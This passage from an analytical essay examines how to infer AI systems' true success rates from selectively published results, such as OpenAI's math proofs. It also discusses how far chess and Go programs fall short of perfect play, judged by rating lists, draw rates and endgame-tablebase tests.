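The October release is also a hand-picked sample, since OpenAI published only the problems on which the model made progress. It is much better evidence than the ten chess games because readers can calculate the share of attempts that succeeded and judge each result separately. A valid proof shows that its theorem is true no matter how many failed proofs OpenAI discarded, whereas winning a chess game doesn't show that the winner's moves were correct.

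Selection can even be part of the method. Suppose a model proves a theorem on 5% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

If a computer can check each attempt, the 49 failures only take up time, and the model and checker together form a useful system with a 92% chance of producing a proof. Without a checker, the user has 50 answers and no way to tell which are right, so advertising the 92% can be misleading. Anyone who reports the 92% should also report the 50 attempts.

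Most of the October results seem to have needed few attempts per problem. OpenAI said that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the problems without a result took just as much computing, the total would be about 32 hours for each problem with a result. At least one result, a theorem about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, did not come from the standard procedure, so strictly it should not count toward the 9.3%, though it still shows something the model can do.

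About 91% of the problems led to no published result, so Marcus (2026) goes too far in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* when he says "we know nothing about the failure rate". But the totals don't show how often the model gave a wrong proof and how often it admitted defeat. If it offered proofs for 400 problems, of which 372 held up, and admitted defeat on the rest, its answers would be right 93% of the time. If it offered a confident proof for all 4,000 and OpenAI's checks threw out 3,628 of them, its answers would be right only 9% of the time. OpenAI would have published the same number of results in both cases. A mathematician who wants to use the model on a new problem needs to know which case is closer to the truth, especially if nobody has time to check the answer.

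OpenAI had provided more of this information in February, on a much smaller scale. First Proof is a set of ten research problems that outside experts wrote as a challenge for AI systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents its model's attempts and explains that the company ran the model on all ten problems. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five proofs were probably correct, several were still under review, and one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong. The model's success rate on this set was therefore between 50% and 90%. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate. Five successes out of ten would give a 95% interval of about 19% to 81%. Still, we can estimate a success rate from them, which we can't do from the ten August results, even though a computer had checked all of those proofs.

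### Stopping early and unpublished tests

A complete record of a match can also mislead if someone looked at the score to decide when to end it. In 100 games without draws between equal players, a given player has a 92% chance of being ahead at some point, so a player who can stop the match at any time can usually report a lead.

Statistical tests don't solve this problem unless they take the stopping rule into account. Suppose an organiser plays 1,000 games between equally strong programs and reports a difference only if the final lead is more than 1.96 standard errors. The organiser will report a difference by luck about 5% of the time. If the organiser instead checks after every 100 games and stops as soon as either program is that far ahead, the chance rises to about 19%. AlphaZero's matches lasted 100 and 1,000 games, and these round numbers suggest, but don't prove, that DeepMind fixed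 the lengths beforehand.

Whole tests can also go unpublished. If a company tests 20 versions of a program that are all exactly as strong as the opponent, each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly stronger, and the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Even if the company reports that version's match completely and honestly, the reader still needs to know about the other 19.

### What to publish with the results

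To infer a success rate from a release, a reader needs:

- the full list of problems or games attempted, and how the developer chose them before seeing any results;
- the outcome of every attempt, with wrong answers counted separately from cases where the system gave no answer;
- the number of tries at each problem, the computing time and any human help;
- the definition of success, including how much credit partial results receive;
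- the planned end of the test, and any other tests of the same system that the developer ran but did not publish;
- a record of errors found after publication.

The October release covers part of this list. OpenAI published the number of problems attempted, an estimate of computing time and a log of withdrawals. But Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them and summaries of the model's reasoning, while the rest came with neither. Those ten are also a selection, so we can't assume that the other prompts were similar.

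When there is too much material to check, a random sample can replace the full record if someone other than the developer draws it. About 216 of the 372 results had no complete Lean proof in the first week. Specialists could pick 50 of them at random and check only those. If all 50 were correct, the error rate among the 216 would probably be below about 6%, by the same 3/n rule used to estimate the highest plausible loss rate of an unbeaten chess program. If OpenAI picked the 50 instead, the specialists would learn only that those 50 were correct.

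## How far are the best chess programs from perfect play?

A match shows how far a chess program is ahead of its opponent, but not how far it is behind a perfect player. Estimates of a perfect player's rating, which chess players call the "rating of God", range from about 3200 to more than 5000, on a scale where the best human players reach about 2850.

### From an error rate to a rating gap

Soon after AlphaZero's first match, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave a short argument in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. Suppose Alice makes an error on 1% of her moves and plays 50 moves per game. She then makes one error every two games, so about half her games contain no error. Against a perfect player she gets an even result from those games and, at worst, loses all the others. Her score is at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, which corresponds to a gap of

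400 × log10(0.75/0.25) ≈ 191 points,

or about 200, as Felten rounds it.

If errors are independent, the share of error-free games is a little higher than half, because some games contain more than one error. The chance of 50 correct moves in a row is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so Alice scores at least 30% and the gap is at most about 145 points. Felten's rougher figure doesn't require independence. If Alice averages half an error per game, at least half her games must be free of errors, however the errors cluster.

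The argument also works if chess isn't a draw. If White can force a win, Alice wins her error-free games as White and loses every game as Black, so her minimum score over both colours is the same.

| Errors per 100 moves | Games without an error | Lowest score against a perfect player | Largest rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 48% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 39% | 78 |
| 1 | 61% | 30% | 145 |
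| 2 | 36% | 18% | 261 |
| 5 | 8% | 4% | 559 |

It is hard to know which row applies to a real program. Felten's 1% was only an example. For AlphaZero, Felten assumed a rating of about 3500 and took a figure of about 3600 for perfect play from Ken Regan's research. That 100-point gap gives AlphaZero an expected score of 36% against a perfect player. If AlphaZero lost every game in which it made an error, this score would correspond to errors on about 0.65% of its moves.

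Felten expected chess programs to stop improving within a few years. Their improvement has slowed but not stopped, according to the Computer Chess Index (2026) ratings of Stockfish at three speeds of play.

| Version | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9 (February 2018) | 3083 | 3289 | 3397 |
| Stockfish 13 (February 2021) | 3363 | 3534 | 3540 |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

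In very long games, Stockfish gained 143 rating points in the first three years and 125 in the next five. We would expect this slowdown if it were approaching perfect play. But draws also compress the rating scale, so a program could keep removing errors at the same pace and gain fewer points.

### Opponents who look for errors

Felten's argument assumes that Alice's error rate is the same against everyone. A very strong opponent could steer the game toward positions where she makes more errors. If that raised her error rate from 1% to 3%, the largest possible rating gap would grow from 145 points to 365. The opponent could also prolong the game. At a 1% error rate, playing 100 moves instead of 50 would raise the largest possible gap to 260 points.

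gennan and moha, in *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, applied similar reasoning to Go in 2020, and another member of the forum, lightvector, raised a related objection. Some moves don't change the value of the position but make it harder to play, so that a real error becomes more likely later. In ordinary games the opponent often relieves this pressure with inaccurate moves of their own. An error rate from ordinary games may therefore be too low for a game against an opponent who never does so.

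Regan avoids this problem by considering every possible opponent from the start. In the University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan calls a strategy "top-class" if its expected score is at least 0.25 against every opposing strategy. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, the Elo formula implies that no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it. Chessdom's *New record* put the Stockfish of early 2025 at 3707 on a list based on TCEC events, so the ceiling on that list would be about 3900. Regan suggests 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

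A top-class program has to vary its moves unless it makes no errors that an opponent can reach. An opponent who knew a winning line against a deterministic program could repeat it every time and never lose with that colour. In the comments on *Truth From Zero?*, Regan proposed a small amount of randomness. The program might choose at random between two moves that shared the best evaluation, but it would always play a move that was ahead by a fifth of a pawn. The opponent could not then be sure of reaching the position where the program goes wrong.

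Nobody has shown that any chess program is top-class. Regan thinks it plausible that the best ones are, on ordinary hardware with two hours per player and 30 extra seconds per move. Matches can't confirm this, because the definition covers opponents that nobody has built, though one opponent that reliably scored more than 75% would refute it. In 2017 Regan had assumed only that the best programs could score 10% to 15% against any strategy, which corresponds to rating gaps of 382 to 301 points. Stockfish was then rated 3226 on the TCEC list, so this assumption puts the ceiling on any player's rating between about 3530 and 3610.

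Newer versions of Stockfish offer a partial test. The developers reported that Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, and that Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 over version 18. Together, these gains would give version 19 a score of about 63% against version 17, well short of 75%, and would account for nearly half of the 191 points that Regan's definition allows. The share is probably smaller under Regan's conditions, since the Computer Chess Index puts version 18 only 27 points above version 17 in very long games.

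### Which perfect player?

Perfect players would not all earn the same rating. Suppose chess is a draw with perfect play, and one perfect player chooses at random among the moves that preserve the draw. If it drew every game against programs rated 3700, its rating would settle at 3700.

Another perfect player might choose, among the same moves, the one that Stockfish is most likely to answer badly. It would win more games and have a higher rating, although neither perfect player ever makes an error. Peter Gerdes made this point in a comment on *Truth From Zero?*, adding that a player who wanted the highest rating wouldn't restrict itself to perfect moves. If it knew how Stockfish worked, it could play a losing move that Stockfish was certain to misjudge.

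Regan replied that the 2017 assumption avoided "making 'perfect play' into a thing", because it concerned how a program does against any strategy. The later definition of top-class has the same advantage. It limits the score of a perfect player, a trap-setter or a specialist in beating Stockfish, but it doesn't establish what rating any of them would have.

### Extrapolating measured errors to zero

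Regan has also estimated the rating of perfect play from the games of ordinary players, using the same kind of computer referee as for the ten AlphaZero games. By the referee's evaluation, stronger players make smaller errors on average. Regan fits a line to the ratings and average errors of many players and extends it to zero error.

In an invented example, players rated 2000 lose an average of 0.10 pawns per move and players rated 2400 lose 0.07, so each reduction of 0.01 corresponds to about 133 rating points. At that rate, reducing the error from 0.07 to zero would add another 933 points, so perfect play would have a rating of about 3333. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in these averages. If the stronger group lost 0.072 instead of 0.070, the estimate would rise by 95 points.

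With real data, Regan found that the points lay very close to a straight line, with an R² above 0.995 (1 would mean that the line passed through every point). In 2017 this method and the assumed score of 10% to 15% both supported an estimate of 3500 to 3600. But a good fit among human players doesn't show that the line stays straight for 700 rating points beyond the best of them.

The newer results in the University at Buffalo notes conflict. Regan used a rescaled average error and the share of moves that match the referee's first choice.

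| Measure and data | Estimated rating of perfect play |
|---|---|
| Average error, straight line, July to December 2024 | 3193 |
| Average error, curved line, January 2025 | about 3500 |
| Titled Tuesday, a blitz tournament on Chess.com | above 4600 |
| Matching the referee on every move | above 5000 |

The lowest figure can't be right on the TCEC scale that Regan used in 2017. Stockfish 8 was rated 3226 on that scale, and it wasn't perfect, since it lost games to AlphaZero. The highest figure is doubtful because leading programs agree on the best move only about 75% of the time at the search depths Regan used, so a perfect player would presumably not match any of them on every move. The line reaches 75% at a rating between 3500 and 4000.

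Regan also lowers the blitz estimate to about 3800. Regan subtracts more than 600 points because people play worse in blitz, by Regan's estimate, and at least 200 because Chess.com ratings are higher than FIDE's. The result still differs by some 600 points from the straight-line estimate for slow games.

The main limitation is the chess program that judges the moves. Regan limits its time and search depth, so it plays at a rating of about 3100 to 3200 and can misjudge the moves of stronger players. Regan therefore wants other evidence for any estimate above 3100. The measurements are good enough to distinguish most human play from computer play, but not a very strong program from a perfect one.

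A reader of *Truth From Zero?* objected that a player with no measured error would share the referee's mistakes, so it's unsurprising if the line ends near the referee's own rating. Regan answered that games by players rated below 2000 already determine the result fairly well, and that using a different referee changes it little. This makes it unlikely that the estimate depends on the peculiarities of one program, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that both referees make.

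### A rating belongs to a list

In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026), a co-founder of ChessBase, argues that no chess player of any kind will ever get much beyond a rating of 4000. Friedel believes that chess is a draw with perfect play, so a program that searches deeply enough can always hold the draw, even against an opponent with perfect knowledge. Ratings must stop rising once programs can do this, at around 4000 by Friedel's estimate.

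If chess is a draw, this is a good argument that there is a ceiling, because no opponent can have a winning record against a program that never loses. But the argument doesn't lead to the number 4000, which Friedel presents as an estimate. A reader, jbuczyna, replied with an estimate of 3800, made around 2010 and based on how the share of draws rose as programs became stronger and had more time. jbuczyna now thinks 3700 might be closer.

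A chess program's rating means little unless we know which rating list it comes from. Stockfish 18, for example, has very different ratings on different lists. Its highest is from CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess programs, and is for Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). CCRL's Chess324 list covers another variant with altered starting positions. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (Rebel) gives a rating for standard chess, based on fast games.

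| List | Source | Rating of Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer Random | Banks | 4093 |
| Chess324 | Banks | 3829 |
| STC Rating List | Rebel | 3804 |
| Very long games | Computer Chess Index | 3665 |
| Short games | Computer Chess Index | 3553 |

The highest and lowest figures are 540 points apart. Two weeks after Friedel's article, sixteen programs were rated above 4000 on the Fischer Random list. Banks's *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* shows that nine were above 4000 the previous December. These ratings don't refute Friedel, because the list covers a different game and has its own scale.

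A list's scale can change even when the programs don't. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3845 on the old Chess324 list. CCRL's tester then restarted the list from scratch, and the newer Stockfish 18 is rated only 3829 on it. Banks advises readers to compare programs by looking at many lists, which is sensible, but averaging the lists would not show what rating perfect play would have.

These lists are also hard to connect to human ratings. According to *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess program that taught itself to evaluate positions, ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, and people and computers have played too few officially rated games to link their pools accurately. In 2017 the best programs were rated about 3200 on the TCEC list and above 3400 on CCRL's, and Regan thought the TCEC list was closer to the human scale. An estimate such as "700 points above the world champion"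 is therefore uncertain by a couple of hundred points, even before anyone considers perfect play.

### What draws can show

Draws might provide evidence that doesn't depend on a rating scale. If chess is a draw, perfect players will draw every game, and stronger players should draw more often than weaker ones, which they do. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in Wilhelm Steinitz's 1886 match with Johannes Zukertort had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches.

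The trend has gone furthest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. Before computers were strong enough to matter, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, as Jon Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The first four rows below come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, and the last from *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess.

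| World championship final | Draws | Games | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 90 | 120 | 75.0% |
| 28th | 116 | 136 | 85.3% |
| 30th | 127 | 136 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 119 | 136 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 126 | 126 | 100% |

The dip in the 32nd final is mostly due to one player, who lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*. Without that player's games, 116 of 120 (97%) were draws. Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. The 34th final began in 2024, and its first 13 finished games were all draws.

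One participant in the Lichess discussion, tpr, concluded that the strongest correspondence players and their computers have "now reached perfect play". The results fit that conclusion, since all 126 games were draws. By the 3/n rule, fewer than about 2.4% of such games would probably have a winner, if the games are independent.

However, the results would look the same if both players regularly missed the same errors, for example because every leading program evaluates a lost position as equal. Finalists who consult the same few programs are especially likely to miss the same errors. Giving those programs five days for each move may not help if they all misevaluate the position in the same way.

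Decisive games between weaker correspondence players don't settle how far the best programs are from perfect play. One participant in a discussion of the question, tpr, cited a recent loss in a qualifying tournament as evidence that programs can still improve. Another replied that even the weak version of Stockfish on Lichess rejects the losing move almost immediately, so the player had probably overruled the computer. There is somewhat better evidence that computing power still matters. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) attributes the Russian team's poor result in the Correspondence Chess Olympiad mainly to sanctions that kept its players from obtaining fast computers. If he is right, players with weaker machines still make errors that others can exploit, though players with the best machines might not.

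Testers reduce the number of draws between programs by choosing openings that favour one side. Of 243,600 fast games in *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025), 64.5% were draws, White won 29.4% and Black won 6.0%. Participants in *ELO rating* explained that TCEC's organisers look for openings in which White is about as likely to win as to draw. With a slightly smaller advantage, almost every game would be a draw. So the share of draws depends heavily on the openings, and a high share isn't always a sign of good play. If an opening gives White a forced win, a draw proves that White made an error.

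Testers have two programs play each opening twice, once with each colour. A perfect player can never lose such a pair of games, because it always scores at least 1 point out of 2. If the opening is a draw with perfect play, the perfect player gets at least half a point in each game. If one side can force a win, the perfect player gets a full point when it plays that side. So any program that loses a pair has made an error, even if nobody knows the value of the opening or can find the bad move.

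By this test, the best programs are still imperfect. Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many pairs against version 18 as it lost. A program that loses a pair must have made at least one error in it, and both versions lost some pairs. These openings lie close to the border between a win and a draw, where a small inaccuracy is most likely to change the result, so the programs may err much less often in games from the normal starting position. To measure an error rate directly, a tester needs positions whose exact values are known, such as those in endgame tablebases.

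## How well do strong programs play where the perfect move is known?

Endgame tablebases contain the exact value of every chess position with at most seven pieces, kings included. A tester can give a program one of these positions and check in the table whether the program's move lowers the value. The same method works for any game small enough to compute completely, and for special positions in larger games. A correct table reveals every error, whereas an opponent may miss some, but the chess tables cover only a small part of the game.

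### Building a table of right answers

The computation runs backward from checkmate. For an ending such as king and rook against king, a program

1. lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, with each side to move;
2. marks a position as lost if the player to move is already checkmated;
3. marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent;
4. marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent;
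5. repeats steps 3 and 4 until no new marks appear.

Unmarked positions are draws. The round in which a position gets its mark gives the distance to mate. Captures and promotions lead to endings with different pieces, so the program needs the tables for those endings first.

Garrido Merchán built two such tables to test hand-written neural networks. The one for king and rook against king contains 175,168 positions with the stronger side to move, and that side can always force mate within 16 moves. The number of positions matched an independent public computation, and the 16-move limit matched a 1970 thesis. Such checks matter because a table can be wrong. In the same study, a language model wrote a network and a table that both treated a king's capture of an undefended rook as illegal. Testing the legality of the network's moves one position at a time did not reveal the bug, which the model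 found only when it played out complete games.

### Keeping a win without winning

Many tablebases also record how long a win takes. *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis by Haque (2021), describes several measures. Depth to mate counts the moves to checkmate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser resists as long as possible. Depth to zeroing counts the moves until the next capture or pawn move, which matters because a player can claim a draw after each side makes fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

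Suppose White can force mate in three moves but plays a move after which mate takes twelve. The position is still won, so the move is not an error if an error is a move that lowers the position's value. This definition doesn't penalise a program for winning slowly, but it also allows a program to keep a won position without ever making progress.

Garrido Merchán's network for king and queen against king does almost exactly this. White can force mate from all 144,508 positions with White to move, and can spoil the win only by giving stalemate or letting Black capture the queen. The network did neither in any position, so it never made an error by this definition. Yet it gave mate in only 9.13% of 3,000 games against a defender that always chose the reply that was worst for the network. The other games reached the move limit, which was three times as long as perfect play ever needs.

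One way to repair the definition is to treat the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move as part of the position. The same arrangement of pieces can then be a win when the count is low and a draw when it is high, so a program that goes too long without making progress eventually makes an error.

### Leela and Stockfish in chess endings

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, combines a neural network with a search, as AlphaZero does. The network gives every legal move a probability and estimates the result of a position on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Without a search, Leela simply plays the move with the highest probability. With one, it runs a number of simulations, each of which follows a line of moves to a new position. At every step the simulation picks the move with the largest value of

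Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average estimate of the positions examined so far after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have tried any move from that position, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term directs early simulations toward moves with a high P. It shrinks as more simulations try a move, so Q matters more.

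Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on nine endings with three or four pieces, using every distinct position in which a player could make an error. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result. The table combines the results for the six four-piece endings, 20,633,233 positions in total, using the counts in Haque's thesis. The weak network comes from early in training.

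| Simulations per move | Errors, weak network | Errors, strong network |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 47,581 (0.23%) |
| 400 | 171,936 (0.83%) | 714 (0.0035%) |
| 800 | 115,659 (0.56%) | 249 (0.0012%) |
| 1,600 | 79,991 (0.39%) | 89 (0.0004%) |

Both training and search greatly reduced errors. Even with 1,600 simulations, the weak network made more errors than the strong network without any search. For the strong network, each doubling of simulations beyond 400 removed almost two thirds of the remaining errors. In the three-piece endings, the strong network made five errors in 54,031 positions without search and none with search. These figures cover single moves, so they don't show whether Leela would win every game from a winning position.

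In one of the remaining errors, White has a pawn one step from promotion, and Black's rook is giving check. Moving the king to d3 or d5 wins, while moving it to c3 only draws. The network gave c3 the highest probability and estimated its value at 0.91, compared with 0.85 for d3. The search kept choosing c3 until, after about 12,000 simulations, it had examined enough later positions to correct the first estimates. In another position, the network's choice was right, but the search switched to a drawing move and needed about 2,700 simulations to switch back.

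Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two programs in seventeen endings with three to five pieces. Using their networks alone, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. A search of up to 400 positions greatly reduced both programs' errors in the four groups of positions where the researchers tried it.

It is hard to judge Stockfish's strength from this comparison. Stockfish's network is small and fast because the program is designed to search a huge number of positions, so a limit of 400 takes away its main advantage. The researchers also set both programs to a rating of 2850, the highest Stockfish's rating setting allows but far below its full strength. Haque notes that Stockfish is designed to play some weaker moves at its lower skill levels. If the rating setting works the same way, some of the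 errors were by design.

Leela's results also varied between the two studies. When each side had one rook, its network made errors in 0.34% of positions in the comparison with Stockfish, but in 0.01% in the earlier test. The researchers used different versions of Leela and different settings, so an error rate applies to a particular network and configuration.

Stockfish's most surprising errors came in the ending of king, queen and rook against king and pawn. Human players rarely miss the chance to capture the last pawn, but Sadmine and colleagues found that White was attacking it in 87% of the won positions where Stockfish's network made an error, compared with 57.5% of those where it didn't. The network's error rate was about 0.39% when the pawn was attacked and 0.08% when it wasn't, so it was about five times as likely to go wrong in positions that people find easy.

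### KataGo in Go endings

Go has no comparable tablebases because the board fills up during the game instead of emptying. Late in the game, the board can split into areas that no longer affect one another. An exact solver can then analyse each area separately and combine the results, which is much faster than searching the whole board.

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They started with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endings and modified them so that the solver could separate the areas. In each problem, White is to play and can win by half a point. They then added positions from the solver's own perfect games and easier variants of one problem. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network found a winning move, alone and with a small search.

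| Test positions | Number | Network alone | Search of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Variants of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The differences between the rows partly reflect how many correct moves each position has. The book problems have only one or two winning moves each, while many of the other positions have between four and ten.

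A program with a small error rate per move can still lose many games. KataGo also played complete games as White against the solver, starting from 120 of the positions from perfect games, all of which are won for White. Haque, Husna and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that KataGo won 109 (90.8%) and lost 11. The solver won all 120 when it played White. If a program finds a winning move 98.3% of the time and has to do so six times in a row, its chance of success is about 0.983⁶, or 90%.

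More search didn't reliably help with the hardest problems. As Husna and Müller raised the search limit from 100 to 102,400 positions, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one of the original problems, White can force a win only by playing K1. KataGo suggested three different losing moves, depending on how long it searched, and never chose K1, even after searching more than 200,000 positions. It put White's chance of winning below 40% after every move it considered. The search could not correct the network here because the network's estimates of later positions were wrong too.

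### Connect Four, Chomp and Nim

Small games let researchers test a program from the first move to the last. Kong, Ram and Yu trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of exact solvers (*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, July 2026). In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses.

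One version of each program learned only from its own games. Another received extra training that rewarded it for agreeing with the solver. Each version played 60 games against itself, and the researchers also tested it on a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

| Game and training | Games with every move right | Right moves in games | Right moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, own games only | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% |
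| Connect Four, with solver's help | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp 9×10, own games only | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp 9×10, with solver's help | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, own games only | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Chomp 10×11, with solver's help | 60 of 60 | 100% | 82.9% |

The Connect Four figures use a stricter standard than the chess studies. That solver scores a fast win above a slow one, so a move that keeps the win but delays it counts as wrong. But the self-trained program also gave away won games. In 14.4% of the positions that were lost for the player to move, that player went on to win, so the opponent must have made a mistake. Kong and colleagues suggest that such games also harm training, because the program learns from the result that a lost position was good.

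In the last row, the program made no errors in 60 complete games but chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. Thirty-five positions is a small sample (the 95% interval for the share of right moves is about 67% to 92%), but six errors are enough to show that the program doesn't play every position perfectly. It had learned the positions that arise in its own games better than those it normally avoids.

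In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguish between a "champion", which always gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an "expert", which finds the best move in every position, much like a weak and a strong solution. Their example comes from Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose there is one heap of two and 100 heaps of one. The first player takes both counters from the larger heap. The players then take the other 100 counters one at a time, starting with the second player, so the first player takes the last one. Knowing that opening move is enough to be a champion of this game, but an expert must also know what to do in all the positions that the move avoids.

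Nim has a simple rule for finding winning moves. The player writes each heap as a sum of different powers of two, then moves so that every power occurs an even number of times across all the heaps. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the two 5s cancel. Since 3 is 2 + 1, its 1 cancels with the heap of 1, leaving an unpaired 2. The winning move therefore takes seven counters from the heap of 9, reducing it to 2.

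Zhou and Riis's AlphaZero-style program missed this move. Its network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters instead, and the search didn't find the right move even with 4,194,304 simulations, more than a thousand times the game's 3,840 positions. According to the reported percentages, the search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in all 4.2 million, too few to correct the network's error.

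The program did worse as the game grew. After training on games with five heaps, its network could tell won positions from lost ones about 90% of the time. With six heaps this fell to a little over 60%, and with seven it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The seven-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions still rose for much of the training, even though its network couldn't judge a typical position.

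Zhou and Riis blame the network's difficulty with parity (whether a number is odd or even). Two control experiments support this explanation. When they replaced the network with a lookup table in the five-heap game, the program chose right moves about twice as often. When they changed the rules so that parity no longer mattered, the original kind of network learned to play well within ten rounds of training. They acknowledge they did not try every network design or setting, so their results don't prove that the method cannot master Nim.

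### Beating one defender and beating every defender

Language models have written networks that play king and rook against king without search, and these networks show how different winning and solving can be. In one of Garrido Merchán's tests, Claude Opus 5 wrote two versions for this ending. One follows general rules, such as giving mate when possible and otherwise restricting the enemy king. The other stores the tablebase itself in its weights.

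| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| General rules, against one strong defender | Mate in 61.79% of cases |
| General rules, against every possible defence | Forced mate from 8.66% of positions |
| Tablebase in the weights, against every possible defence | Forced mate from 100% of positions |

White can always win this ending, so a perfect player would score 100% in each test. The 61.79% is the first version's score against a single way of choosing Black's moves. The 8.66% counts only positions where the network checkmates Black whatever Black plays. If Black has three possible replies on each of four turns, there are 81 lines of play. A network that checkmates Black in 80 of them still fails the position, because one defence works.

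A computer can check every defence without playing every game, because the network always plays the same move in the same position and only Black has a choice. It can start with a list of the positions where the network checkmates in one move, then keep adding positions in which every reply to the network's move leads to a position already on the list. When the list stops growing, it contains exactly the positions from which the network forces mate.

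Garrido Merchán warns against treating the two percentages as measurements on one scale, because the opposition is defined differently for each. But if the network mates against every defence from a position, it must also mate against this particular defender. If both percentages refer to the same set of positions, the network would beat this defender from about 53% of the positions in which some other defence would save Black, and only about one in seven of its wins against this defender would be guaranteed against every defence.

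The study's table describes this defender as optimal, but even an optimal defender may not be the hardest for an imperfect attacker to beat. Optimal defence usually means delaying mate as long as possible against perfect play. A move that would lose quickly to a perfect player might lead to a position where this network makes a mistake. To find the network's weaknesses, a defender has to take into account the moves the network actually plays, as the every-defence test does.

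Weaker opponents can make a network look much better still. In a separate attempt at the same ending, Grok 4.7 wrote a network that checkmated a randomly moving king in 78.5% of games, but an optimal defender in only 2.5%.

### Do these error rates apply to the full game?

Positions with few pieces are probably easier than most of the game, because they offer fewer moves and often need shorter plans. Leela made more errors with four pieces than with three, and Husna and Müller describe some five-piece endings as far too hard for even its strongest network with a deep search. This suggests that error rates from small endings understate the error rate in the full game.

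A rough calculation supports this. With 400 simulations, Leela misplayed about one in 29,000 four-piece positions. At that rate, about one 50-move game in 580 would contain an error. AlphaZero lost one in 50 games against Stockfish from popular openings, although it examined far more than 400 positions per move. If those openings are draws, AlphaZero made errors more than ten times as often as expected from the four-piece rate, even without counting errors that Stockfish failed to punish.

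There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A tablebase test gives equal weight to every arrangement of the pieces, including many that almost never occur in real games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that a few positions occur extremely often in the games of AlphaZero-style programs, while most are very rare. The frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law: if positions are ranked from most to least common, a position's frequency is inversely proportional to a power of its rank.

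In the simplest case, the second most common position occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Out of a million positions, the 1,000 most common would then account for 52% of all occurrences. A program that played only those 1,000 correctly would be right 52% of the time in ordinary games, but only 0.1% of the time in a test that weighted all positions equally.

Networks may also play rare positions worse because they see few of them in training. Haque and colleagues found that, without search, Leela's network made more errors at distances from mate that had fewer positions in the tablebase. They had not counted how often those positions appeared in Leela's training games, so the explanation is uncertain. The Connect Four results are consistent with it, since the self-trained program chose the right move 78.5% of the time in its own games but only 58.9% of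 the time in random positions. In 9×10 Chomp, however, the program that had the solver's help did better in the random positions than in its games.

How well a program plays also depends on the game. Neural networks have particular trouble with parity, which decides every position in Nim but seldom decides one in chess. Zhou and Riis constructed a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's network gave the highest probability to a losing move in that position, but its search corrected the error after examining only a few positions. Kong and colleagues warn against applying their results beyond Connect Four and Chomp.

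Tournament programs can also consult tablebases during a game, which removes their errors in small endings but doesn't improve their play elsewhere. Some of the weaknesses that cause those errors appear in ordinary games too. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game against Stockfish 12 in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela did not find the mate even after examining more than a million positions, because its network directed the search toward other moves.

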